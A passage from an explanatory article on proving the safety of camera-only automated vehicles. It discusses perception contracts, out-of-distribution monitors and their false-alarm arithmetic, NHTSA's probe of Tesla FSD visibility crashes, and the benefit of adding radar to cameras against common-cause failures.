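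In general, let x be the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, e the conditions, such as light and weather, and h(x, e) the perception system's estimate. The controller g turns an estimate into an action, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states. A contract M lists the acceptable estimates M(x) for each state, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state x in R and all conditions e in the ODD, the estimate h(x, e) is in M(x).
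- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is also in R.

If the vehicle starts in R, conformance makes the first estimate acceptable, and correctness keeps the vehicle in R after the next step. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the vehicle stays safe as long as both conditions hold. Engineers can prove correctness with established methods from control theory and software verification because it involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion. Such a proof covers the closed loop, in which each action changes what the camera sees next.

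Conformance still depends on the network. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that nobody can prove conformance formally, because no formal specification states which images belong to which true state. Engineers have to test it instead, but they don't have to list every object that could cause an error, because the contract limits the error whatever its cause.

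Other forms of closed-loop verification have the same gap in different places. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that replaces the perception network with a table of how often it outputs one position when the true position is another. A program uses the table to calculate the probability that an aircraft will leave a taxiway, but the result is only as good as the images used to build the table. In another method, a generative network replaces the camera so engineers can analyse the whole loop mathematically. The resulting proof covers only the images that the generative network can produce.

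### From lane keeping to cruise control

The Illinois researchers started with simulated lane keeping. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) calculated the largest perception errors the vehicle could tolerate and remain safe, then tested how often a lane-detection network called LaneNet stayed within those limits. It did so more than 90 per cent of the time in some conditions and much less often in others.

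Astorga and colleagues then learned contracts from 24,144 simulated images of two-, four- and six-lane roads by day and at dawn. They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and found a contract for each one, for speeds of about 9 to 11 km/h. They tested the contracts on 800 simulated 20-second drives. The contracts correctly classified 99.9 per cent of new estimates as safe or unsafe in regions where all the training images had led to safe actions, and 80 to 89 per cent in the other regions. They write that the system was evidently not safe with its current network, which often failed when the vehicle was at the edge of the road and facing outwards.

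Later work uses contracts to find a suitable operational design domain. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) identifies a low sun as a possible danger for automated aircraft landing.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until a contract can guarantee that an aircraft returns to its planned path. They use simulated images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, varying light, sun angle and snow cover.

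Their conformance guarantee is statistical. Engineers draw states and conditions from a distribution they have chosen, and the number of samples needed is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

where t is the permitted gap between measured and true conformance and δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. With δ = 0.05, a gap of 1 per cent takes about 15,000 samples, and a gap of one in a million takes 1.5 trillion. The published algorithm also fits the contract and measures its conformance on the same samples, so an assessor should ask for a fresh set. Even then, the result applies only to the chosen distribution of light, sun and snow.

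In September 2026 the group posted *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), which presents a method for correcting perception while the vehicle drives. The vehicle does not know its true state, so it cannot check a contract directly. The method instead uses the contract in reverse to find every true state that could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of these were real. If the estimated distance is 40 metres but the true distance could be anything from 30 to 45, the vehicle drives as if it were 30.

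They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception. With learned perception, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but left its lane or crashed in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average driving time in them by only 2.8 per cent.

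Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to violations of the conformance condition, so the results do not contradict their proof. But the set of possible states came from a second network trained on about 5,000 examples, and on test data the set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. At ten estimates a second, that is nearly one violation a second, though most violations do no harm. The system also measured distance with a simulated depth camera and used detectors from 2018 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the best current camera-only perception.

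### A margin that grows with uncertainty

A fixed limit on perception error can fail when the camera input is unlike the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) raises the limit as a score of the input's unfamiliarity increases. It uses a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller may choose only actions that keep this value from falling too fast, allowing for perception errors up to the limit.

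To convert the score into an error limit, Yun and Azizan divide the error on each calibration example by its score and take the largest ratio. During driving, they multiply the current score by this ratio. The procedure resembles conformal prediction but guarantees nothing for inputs from a different distribution, and they present their results as empirical.

In one simulation, a model racing car with lidar learned to estimate the position of small round obstacles, then faced much larger squares, triangles and stars in 1,000 runs for each controller. With an ordinary barrier function, it collided in 18 per cent of runs. With the growing margin, it never collided, but it got stuck in 3.9 per cent of runs using one uncertainty score and 66.3 per cent using another.

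A second simulation used a four-legged robot with a camera, trained with a spherical obstacle in clear conditions and tested with a cube in simulated dense fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary controller and in none with the new one. It had no destination to reach, so the test did not penalise excessive caution.

Two details make these results less reassuring for a safety case. With the score that rarely left the racing car stuck, the margin covered the true error in distance only 21 per cent of the time, so the car avoided the obstacles even though the premise of a safety proof was usually false. Yun and Azizan also removed outliers from the calibration data, including examples with a low uncertainty score and a substantial error, which are the confident mistakes a safety case most needs to cover. When they kept the outliers, the car got stuck in 72 per cent of runs.

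None of these experiments used a full-size car on a road. The Donkey Car was the only physical vehicle, and the tests of contracts and of ATOM-CBF for ground vehicles were all done in simulation.

### Where the size of the shift comes from

Suppose a share u of road hours involves conditions missing from the test data. The test data would look the same whether u were zero or 1 per cent, so the developer cannot work out from them which is true. The developer therefore needs another source for the distance between the test and road distributions.

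Engineers can use weather records to estimate the part of the shift that comes from known conditions, such as fog, becoming more common, but not the part that comes from unfamiliar images within a condition, such as those of the polished trailer. Weber and colleagues note that some shifts could in principle be estimated from unlabelled road images, but that this problem remains largely unsolved in realistic settings.

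Driving reveals new kinds of hours only as often as they occur. In the example from the first section, u could be at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ with r_U set to 1, and the same limit applies to the total variation distance. Even if engineers could recognise every new kind of hour, showing that new hours are this rare would take 60 million hours of driving without encountering one. A fleet that had driven that many hours without harm could meet the target by counting failures, without the bound. For rare new inputs, the distance is therefore an assumption in the safety case.

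Contracts have the same weakness, because the real system may not conform to them. If the camera sees only reflected road in the back of the trailer, the estimated distance is far outside the contract, and the proof no longer applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) similarly criticizes existing methods because their guarantees depend on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution. Its alternative, developed by the University of Florida's TEA Lab with colleagues in Illinois, allows for a range of probabilities. It pairs each safety guarantee with a validation step that measures how well the guarantee applies to the real world.

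Supporters of mathematical bounds reply that every safety case assumes something about the difference between testing and the road. The assumption that "the test images resemble the streets" contains no number that anyone could dispute. If a developer instead states that the difference is at most 0.001, an assessor can ask for the reason, recalculate the result with 0.01, and refuse approval if that result is unacceptable.

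A contract is easier to challenge because it is stated in metres. Engineers can compare every camera estimate on a test vehicle with an accurate reference sensor and find violations even when nothing dangerous happened. Astorga and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose network detects two lanes where there are three. At low speed the vehicle stays safe, so checking only its behaviour would not reveal the error. The estimate still violates the contract because the same error would be dangerous at a higher speed.

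This reply is convincing for errors that engineers can measure. A developer who finds violations in low sun can exclude low sun from the ODD or reduce the speed. In ordinary service, however, a camera-only vehicle has no reference distance to check its estimates against, and it produces no estimate at all for a trailer it never detects. To notice the problem before a crash, the vehicle needs some other sign that its perception has failed.

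## The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back

A runtime monitor can detect, before a crash, that a camera-only vehicle cannot interpret the scene. When the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle falls back by slowing down, stopping or handing over to a driver. Supporters of this approach argue that a vehicle can stop for an overturned boat without recognizing it, provided the alarm comes early enough.

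The argument is attractive because one response covers many causes, so the developer needs no list of strange objects. Stopping is also far simpler than driving on. At 40 km/h, the shuttle stops within about 22 metres once the brakes take effect, whatever is in front of it. Engineers can also use the alarms to identify scenes the safety case left out. In the risk formula, a monitor lowers r_U and leaves u unchanged.

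### What remains of r_U

With a monitor on board, an unmodelled hour can still end in harm because the monitor misses the problem, or because it raises the alarm and the fallback fails or comes too late. Let m be the chance that the monitor misses the problem, c the chance of harm in an hour with such a miss, and f the chance of harm in an hour in which the monitor does raise the alarm. Then

r_U = m c + (1 − m) f

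In the first section's example, r_U could be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of problems has m = 0.05. If every miss led to harm, r_U would be at least 0.05, which is 100 times the limit. The developer would have to show that at most one miss in 100 leads to harm, assuming the fallback never fails. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 alarms adds 0.95 × 0.001 = 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ to r_U, which is nearly twice the limit.

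The value of c may also be higher than the average danger of an unmodelled hour. Many monitors rely on signs of uncertainty in the perception network, so the inputs they miss are often those the network gets wrong with high confidence, and the planner receives no signal to slow down.

### How a monitor scores an image

A monitor calculates a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of ways to calculate this score. It distinguishes filters, which are part of the perception network, from wrappers, which run a second algorithm around it. A filter needs less computing, but its performance depends closely on the network it is supposed to check.

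The cheapest scores use the network's output. For each class k, a classifier calculates a number z_k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest probability is low, but these probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network with two classes gives an ordinary pedestrian a logit of 8 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "car", and gives a person in a parade costume 4 and −3. The difference is 7 in both cases, so the probability of "pedestrian" is 99.9 per cent for each. The energy score instead uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is about 8 for the ordinary pedestrian and 4 for the person in costume, so a monitor could tell them apart.

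Other monitors use features, the numbers that the network calculates from an image shortly before its output. Engineers record the mean μ of the features for each class in the training data, and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features v, the Mahalanobis distance from the class is

D = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

The distance is large if the image differs from the class average in a way that training images rarely do.

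Density methods train a separate model to estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. Reconstruction methods, such as SMIRK's autoencoder, use the reconstruction error as the score. Hodge and colleagues note that this error is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs are hardest to tell apart.

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task. They mostly agree on familiar images, so disagreement suggests that an image is unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and similar approximations adequate for verification and for systems with low safety requirements, but not for most safety-critical monitoring during operation.

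Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, let engineers describe familiar conditions in words. One monitor in the review uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to flag camera images that do not fit descriptions such as clear, bright and open roads. In another test, CLIP was over 90 per cent accurate at recognising unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. But the testers had supplied the names of the unfamiliar classes, which developers cannot do for objects they have not anticipated.

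None of these families is clearly the best. The review cites a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no score excelled across all data sets and networks, though the simplest, the largest output probability, did best overall.

### Uses before and after release

Developers can use the same scores long before a vehicle drives. Hodge and colleagues assign them different roles at each stage of development.

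| Stage | Role of OOD detection | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define the boundary of familiar conditions and set required rates of detection and false alarms | None yet |
| Data collection | Find gaps in the coverage of the ODD, and find images or labels that don't belong | Generative models, foundation models, output confidence, reconstruction |
| Training and verification | Find conditions in which the network is overconfident or has learned too little | Output confidence, feature distance, density, ensembles |
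| Operation | Flag single strange images, gradual shifts and new scenarios | Reconstruction, feature distance, foundation models |

The case for using detection scores in the early stages is strong because mistakes there do little harm. If a score wrongly flags a training image, an engineer can check the image and dismiss the flag, whereas in traffic the same mistake may make a vehicle brake. Early use still requires care. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, whose work the review describes, tested 20 detection methods on networks trained with unreliable labels. Detection became worse overall, and many methods could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified.

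A monitor also has to detect both sudden and gradual changes. A failed street light changes the scene at once, but a camera lens that slowly clouds over may never produce a single image strange enough to trigger an alarm. To find gradual changes, engineers compare batches of recent images with the training data. If they find one, they may have to retrain the network and then revise the monitor and the safety case.

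### Five hundred false alarms for each true one

Suppose that one hour in 10,000 is unmodelled, and that a monitor detects 95 per cent of unmodelled hours and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of modelled ones. A million hours of driving contain 100 unmodelled hours, of which the monitor detects 95. They also contain 999,900 modelled hours, and 5 per cent of these is 49,995. That makes

49,995 / 95 ≈ 526

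false alarms for each true one. The monitor is right fairly often in both kinds of hour, yet only about one alarm in 500 is real, because modelled hours are so much more common.

Researchers often rank monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor in this example has an AUROC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Even so, if the developer raised the threshold until only one modelled hour in 10,000 produced a false alarm, detection would fall from 95 to about 33 per cent, and there would still be three false alarms for each true one.

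Unnecessary fallbacks can themselves cause harm. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means one unnecessary fallback in every 20 modelled hours. If one in a million of these caused harm, they would add 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to r_M. In the running example, that would use up all of the 10⁻⁷ target that remained for unmodelled hours.

At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per frame means 1,800 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several high scores in a row before raising an alarm, but whatever makes a harmless scene look strange usually persists, just as the cause of a missed detection does. SMIRK's autoencoder rejected the same construction worker in image after image. Three false alarms in a row would therefore usually be more common than the one in 8,000 expected if frames were independent. Each additional frame of waiting also adds 1.1 metres to the shuttle's stopping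 distance.

Supporters reply that not every alarm has to stop the vehicle. If an ambiguous score only makes the shuttle slow from 40 to 30 km/h, a false alarm does little harm, and engineers can reserve hard braking for the highest scores. This is a good answer for fog and low sun, where slowing down helps, but it is less convincing for a polished trailer directly ahead, because the shuttle has to stop and an ambiguous score would only slow it down.

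### What no score can guarantee

Better scores would ease this trade-off, but *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. Any usable monitor accepts most familiar images, and a new distribution could consist entirely of images that the monitor accepts. The monitor would then detect nothing, whereas raising alarms at random in 5 per cent of cases would catch 5 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

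Density models have sometimes given unfamiliar images a higher probability than the images they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the estimated density and show that even a very small error can make detection fail. A better density model might therefore help, but a developer cannot tell from familiar images alone whether its estimates are accurate enough on unfamiliar ones.

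In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) examine whether a monitor trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance as its training data grows. They prove that this is impossible in several general settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and the unfamiliar ones may follow any distribution. They also identify conditions under which it is possible, and argue that some practical applications meet them.

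The polished trailer is an example of overlap. If its rear reflects the road so well that the image could equally show an empty lane, no score calculated from that image can distinguish the two. A sequence of images contains more information, because a reflection moves differently from a real road surface as the vehicle approaches, but a monitor that scores frames one at a time cannot use that information.

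Monitors can still work well in practice, since most strange objects do not look like an empty road. But, as Burton and Herd objected, engineers can measure how well they work only on inputs that someone has specified as unfamiliar, and Hodge and colleagues warn that measured performance depends heavily on the examples chosen. The test evidence therefore depends on a list of strange objects, which the approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

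### Novelty, doubt and error

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more specific objection to the common scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two. Shown an aeroplane, it may confidently answer "cat" or "dog" because the picture contains one of those features. Output confidence measures how clearly an image belongs to one known class rather than another, and feature distance measures how far its features lie from those of the training images. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from the training distribution.

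A classifier's uncertainty and features can be poor guides to whether an input is unfamiliar. A distant figure at dusk could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, so high uncertainty is appropriate even if the training data contain thousands of such figures. Features that distinguish cars from lorries may not help to recognise that a boat is neither. Li, Lu and colleagues find that larger networks, more data and combinations of scores do not remove this problem, and that density models also have limitations.

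In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues (2023) argue that a monitor's goal should be to predict when the network will be wrong, whether or not the input is new. Hodge and colleagues likewise criticise studies that treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing, because a system can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on a familiar one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 of a million driving hours are unmodelled, and that perception fails dangerously in 10 of those hours and in 50 of the modelled ones. A perfect novelty monitor would raise 100 alarms, 90 of them unnecessary, and miss 50 of the 60 failures. A perfect error monitor would raise 60 alarms and miss none.

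For driving, this makes error prediction the better goal, and engineers could narrow it to errors that are dangerous at the current distance and speed, as a perception contract does. But engineers need known errors to train or evaluate an error monitor, and those errors come from labelled data. The resulting evidence mostly supports a lower r_M. To claim a lower r_U, the developer has to assume that errors on unmodelled inputs resemble the known ones, which is doubtful for an object that the network misses with high confidence.

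### Risk and coverage on driving images

Whichever target a developer chooses, the safety case needs a measure that connects the monitor's threshold to the risk. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses the trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs the monitor accepts, and risk, the error rate among those inputs.

For example, suppose a network makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, a rate of 5 per cent. The monitor rejects 1,000 images, including 400 of the errors. Coverage is then 90 per cent, and the risk is 100 errors in 9,000 images, or 1.1 per cent. A stricter threshold lowers both coverage and risk. A safety engineer can set the highest acceptable risk, find the corresponding coverage, and decide whether a vehicle is useful if its monitor rejects 10 per cent of images.

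Henriksson tested outlier rejection on small images and then on public driving data sets. It reduced the effect of unfamiliar inputs in both, which is encouraging because road scenes are far more complex than the small images in many out-of-distribution studies. But the measured risk depends on the mix of images in the data set, and the vehicle still needs a safe response when an image is rejected.

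In his experiments, how well OOD detectors performed also varied with the stage of training at which he applied them. A monitor may therefore perform worse after developers retrain the perception network, so they have to test it again each time.

Results under strong shifts are less reassuring, as Mao and colleagues showed with a simulated racing car. Hodge and colleagues also say that a monitor sensitive enough to detect a slightly different kind of object often reacts to noise or a change in the weather as well. This is a problem because a vehicle should respond differently to a blurred road sign than to an unfamiliar one.

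### Time to fall back

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a car drives at 100 km/h towards a stationary lorry in fog and hands over to its driver, who takes 2.5 seconds to grasp the situation and start braking. With two seconds' warning, the car would hit the lorry before braking started. With an earlier warning, the car travels 69 metres before braking starts and then, slowing at 6 m/s², another 64 metres before it stops. The alarm therefore has to come at least 133 metres before the lorry, or 4.8 seconds at 100 km/h.

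In an ADS with a high level of automation, the system has to carry out the fallback itself. It can begin before it has detected any obstacle, by keeping its stopping distance shorter than the distance at which its cameras work reliably. The shuttle brakes at 2.86 m/s² and needs about half a second to confirm an object and apply the brakes. If fog reduces reliable detection to 15 metres, its speed v has to satisfy

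0.5 v + v² / (2 × 2.86) ≤ 15

so it may drive at no more than about 28 km/h. The calculation requires a good estimate of the detection range. It also covers only changed appearance. If the cameras would miss a polished trailer at any distance, the lower speed makes the crash less severe but doesn't prevent it.

More elaborate fallbacks have similar gaps. Hodge and colleagues describe a switching method by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a vehicle could soon reach. If any of them is unsafe, a simpler safety controller takes over. On a road, that calculation needs the positions of obstacles, and a camera-only vehicle gets them from the perception system that may have failed. Another method, FORTRESS, uses foundation models to generate a fallback when one is needed and accepts it if it does not come close to a known failure, so it can accept a fallback that leads to a failure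 missing from its list. Pulling over also depends on the cameras, because the vehicle needs them to find a free place at the roadside even after their input has been judged unreliable.

### Tesla's degradation detection

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD concerns a monitor already in use on public roads. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the system and warn the driver, who provides the fallback because FSD is a driver-assistance system.

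After a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, that October and closed it on 18 March 2026, with the findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. One person died and one was injured.

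In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In the formula, the missing alerts count toward m and the late ones toward f. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even on Tesla's account, it would probably have made no difference in the other six. Three out of nine is a poor basis for estimating a detection rate. Even in a random sample, it would be compatible with any rate from about 7 to 70 per cent, and these nine cases came to NHTSA's attention because they ended in crashes. NHTSA could not count the occasions when an alert worked and nothing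 happened. It also believes that limitations Tesla described in its data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's opening summary extends the concern to the degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated", and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, the engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall.

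Tesla's public statements about FSD are hard to reconcile. Tesla states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which implies that a driver who sees fog should take over without waiting for an alert. But the company has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, quotes broader claims as well, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether each claim is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

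The crashes are a warning for safety cases that rely on monitoring, although they are not evidence of how often a driverless car would crash, because an ADS can have a different monitor and its own fallback. Glare, fog and dust are ordinary conditions that any developer can anticipate and test for, and an object that nobody has imagined should be harder to detect. Driver supervision doesn't fully address the concern. According to NHTSA, the drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

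In much of the letter, NHTSA asks for the quantities that this approach depends on, including the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for both versions of the detector, along with their thresholds. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and how long the system then takes to alert the driver. Another question is why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Such a change could raise f without affecting detection if fewer drivers notice the alert in time.

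NHTSA also asks about changes made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility. It wants to know whether those changes also affected the rate of missed detections, the trade-off that the base-rate calculation predicts. Other questions are about the role of radar.

The letter set a deadline of 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended it to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on driver alerts and false slowdowns, but not for the request for the detector's error counts. By early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have published those counts or reached a conclusion, so outsiders still cannot calculate how often the detector misses poor visibility or how many false alarms it raises.

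## The case for a second sensor, and the case for cameras alone

A vehicle with radar can still receive a clear echo from a lorry that fog has hidden from its cameras. If the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it hits the obstacle only when both miss it. The developer then doesn't have to predict which unfamiliar inputs will make the cameras fail, or wait for the cameras to become nearly perfect. In the risk formula, a second sensor lowers both r_M and r_U, provided it still works when the cameras fail.

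### What each sensor measures

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Lidar sends out laser pulses and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, compares the sensors roughly as follows.

| Sensor | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
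| Camera | Fine detail, colour, signs and lane lines; low price | Poor in low light; misled by adversarial patterns |
| Lidar | Precise distance and shape in all directions | An attacker's laser can add points that aren't there |
| Radar | Distance and speed, including in rain and fog | Coarse resolution |

Radar works better in fog than cameras or lidar because of its wavelength. Fog droplets are larger than the wavelengths of visible light and lidar lasers, so they scatter both. A typical car radar has a wavelength of about four millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a droplet, so its waves pass through with little loss. Lidar therefore adds less protection than radar in thick fog, although it is a great help at night. Radar also works in glare and darkness because it doesn't depend on light.

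The polished trailer is an example of how camera and lidar can fail together. Its steel rear can deflect a laser pulse onto the road, so the echo returns late and the lidar registers a surface far beyond the trailer's rear. Both sensors may then show an open lane. Radar should get a strong echo from a flat steel plate that faces it squarely, but a tilted plate deflects most of the radio waves too.

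Radar can also miss the stationary car from the earlier examples. Engineers use the speed that radar measures to separate moving vehicles from background objects such as bridges and signs. A stopped car has the same measured speed as a bridge, so a filter that discards the background can discard the car too.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose that the cameras dangerously miss an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the radar once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together at a rate of

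10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

per hour, which is exactly the target used since the first section. Neither sensor comes close to that target alone.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the camera failures have a cause that also disables the radar, such as wet snow covering the front of the vehicle. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With s for the shared fraction and q for the radar's failure rate in the remaining cases, the joint rate is

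10⁻⁴ × [s + (1 − s) q] = 10⁻⁴ × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001] ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

This is 50 times the target, and almost all of it comes from the shared failures. A radar ten times as reliable would lower it by only about 2 per cent. To meet the target, the developer would have to keep s below 0.1 per cent, however reliable the radar was otherwise.

The failures can be related without having a single physical cause. Suppose both sensors fail only in heavy snow, which makes up 1 per cent of hours, and that in snow the cameras fail once in 100 hours and the radar once in 10. Their average rates are still 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Even if the failures are independent within the snowy hours, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the product of the average rates.

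A second sensor is still worth having. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the vehicle misses obstacles one-twentieth as often as it would with cameras alone. The benefit could matter even more for unmodelled inputs, where the limit on r_U in the running example was 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the cameras fail dangerously in one unmodelled hour in 100, cameras alone exceed that limit by a factor of twenty. Adding a radar that shares 5 per cent of those failures brings r_U down almost exactly to the limit. The developer then has to show a shared fraction of about 5 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, but has to show it for unmodelled conditions, where the sensors may share more failures.

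### Estimating the shared fraction

A developer can record camera and radar data on ordinary drives and later work out which obstacles were there, using information the vehicle lacked at the time, such as images taken from closer up or data from an extra reference sensor. The developer can then list the dangerous camera failures and count how many the radar shared.

If the radar shared none of 60 camera failures, the 3/n rule puts the shared fraction s below 5 per cent. At one camera failure in 10,000 hours, collecting 60 failures takes 600,000 hours of driving, which is feasible for a fleet. Showing that s is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 camera failures with none shared, or 30 million hours. The developer could demonstrate the 10⁻⁷ target directly with the same 30 million hours, so splitting the risk between two sensors saves no driving.

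An obstacle that both sensors miss leaves no disagreement in the log, so the developer cannot find it by comparing the sensors with each other instead of labelling the data. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals they never caught. Suppose both sensors detect a million obstacles, the cameras alone detect 1,000 and the radar alone detects 100. The ecologists' formula gives an estimate of 1,000 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 obstacles missed by both. But the formula is valid only if the sensors miss obstacles independently, which is what the developer wanted to test. If the shared fraction were 5 per cent, both sensors would have missed about five obstacles, and the three counts could be the same.

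Engineers can find shared causes of failure faster by staging failures, for example by driving towards obstacles through artificial fog or with dirt on the sensors. To turn the results into a value for s, however, they must know how often each cause occurs on the road. They can also stage only the causes they have thought of.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla removed the forward radar from its new cars in May 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its engineers tried to dissuade Elon Musk, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Electrek, which openly criticizes Tesla's decision, also quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would therefore be safer than cameras with radar. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution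 radar would be better still, but said no such radar existed at the time.

Electrek points out that high-resolution radars are now widely available. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article marked as AI-generated, Tesla developed one and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars before dropping it. If that account is right, Tesla's objection is not limited to the coarse radar of 2021.

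Another argument for cameras alone is that people drive almost entirely by sight. Road builders design signs, lane markings and traffic lights to be seen, and radar can't read them. A vehicle needs excellent camera perception in any case, so supporters would rather spend the effort there. Human driving shows that images usually contain enough information to drive as well as a person, but not that a particular network extracts it. In dense fog or direct glare, the information may be missing from the image. Careful drivers slow down in these conditions, and a camera-only vehicle would have to do the same.

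Tesla has also worked on the cameras themselves. In July 2025 it gave NHTSA a presentation on direct photon counting, its technique for handling glare, and asked the agency to keep marked parts confidential (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

The remaining argument is that cameras are cheap, so a company can put them in millions of cars and learn from far more driving. Tesla has said in a post that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". NHTSA quotes the post in its July 2026 letter and asks Tesla whether it is accurate. Tesla's conclusion doesn't follow, because recording a rare event once doesn't show that the network learned to handle it, and with a heavy tail the next surprise will usually be of a new kind.

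The cost argument has also weakened. Tesla built a large fleet with radar before 2021, so radar was evidently affordable. Lidar now costs on the order of 1,000 yuan and is appearing in cars priced around 100,000 yuan, according to 试驾备忘录. The main question for a developer choosing sensors today is therefore whether an extra sensor would improve or worsen the vehicle's decisions.

### When the sensors disagree

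The earlier calculation assumed that the vehicle brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle. If it brakes only when both do, it fails to brake whenever either sensor misses the obstacle. The rate of dangerous misses is then about 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour, eleven times the rate with cameras alone. An extra sensor can therefore make a vehicle more dangerous, as Musk argued.

Braking whenever either sensor reports an obstacle also has a drawback. Suppose the radar reports a nonexistent obstacle once every 100 hours, and once every 10,000 hours the cameras miss a real one that the radar detects. Over a million hours, the radar would report 10,000 nonexistent obstacles and 100 real ones that the cameras missed. About 99 per cent of the reports from radar alone would be false, so a driver would soon regard the radar as a nuisance.

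The safety case has to compare the harm the radar causes with the harm it prevents. If one in 10,000 unnecessary brakings leads to a harmful rear-end collision, the radar's false reports cause one such collision in a million hours. Its real reports prevent up to 100 crashes in the same time. With these numbers, the radar is clearly worth having.

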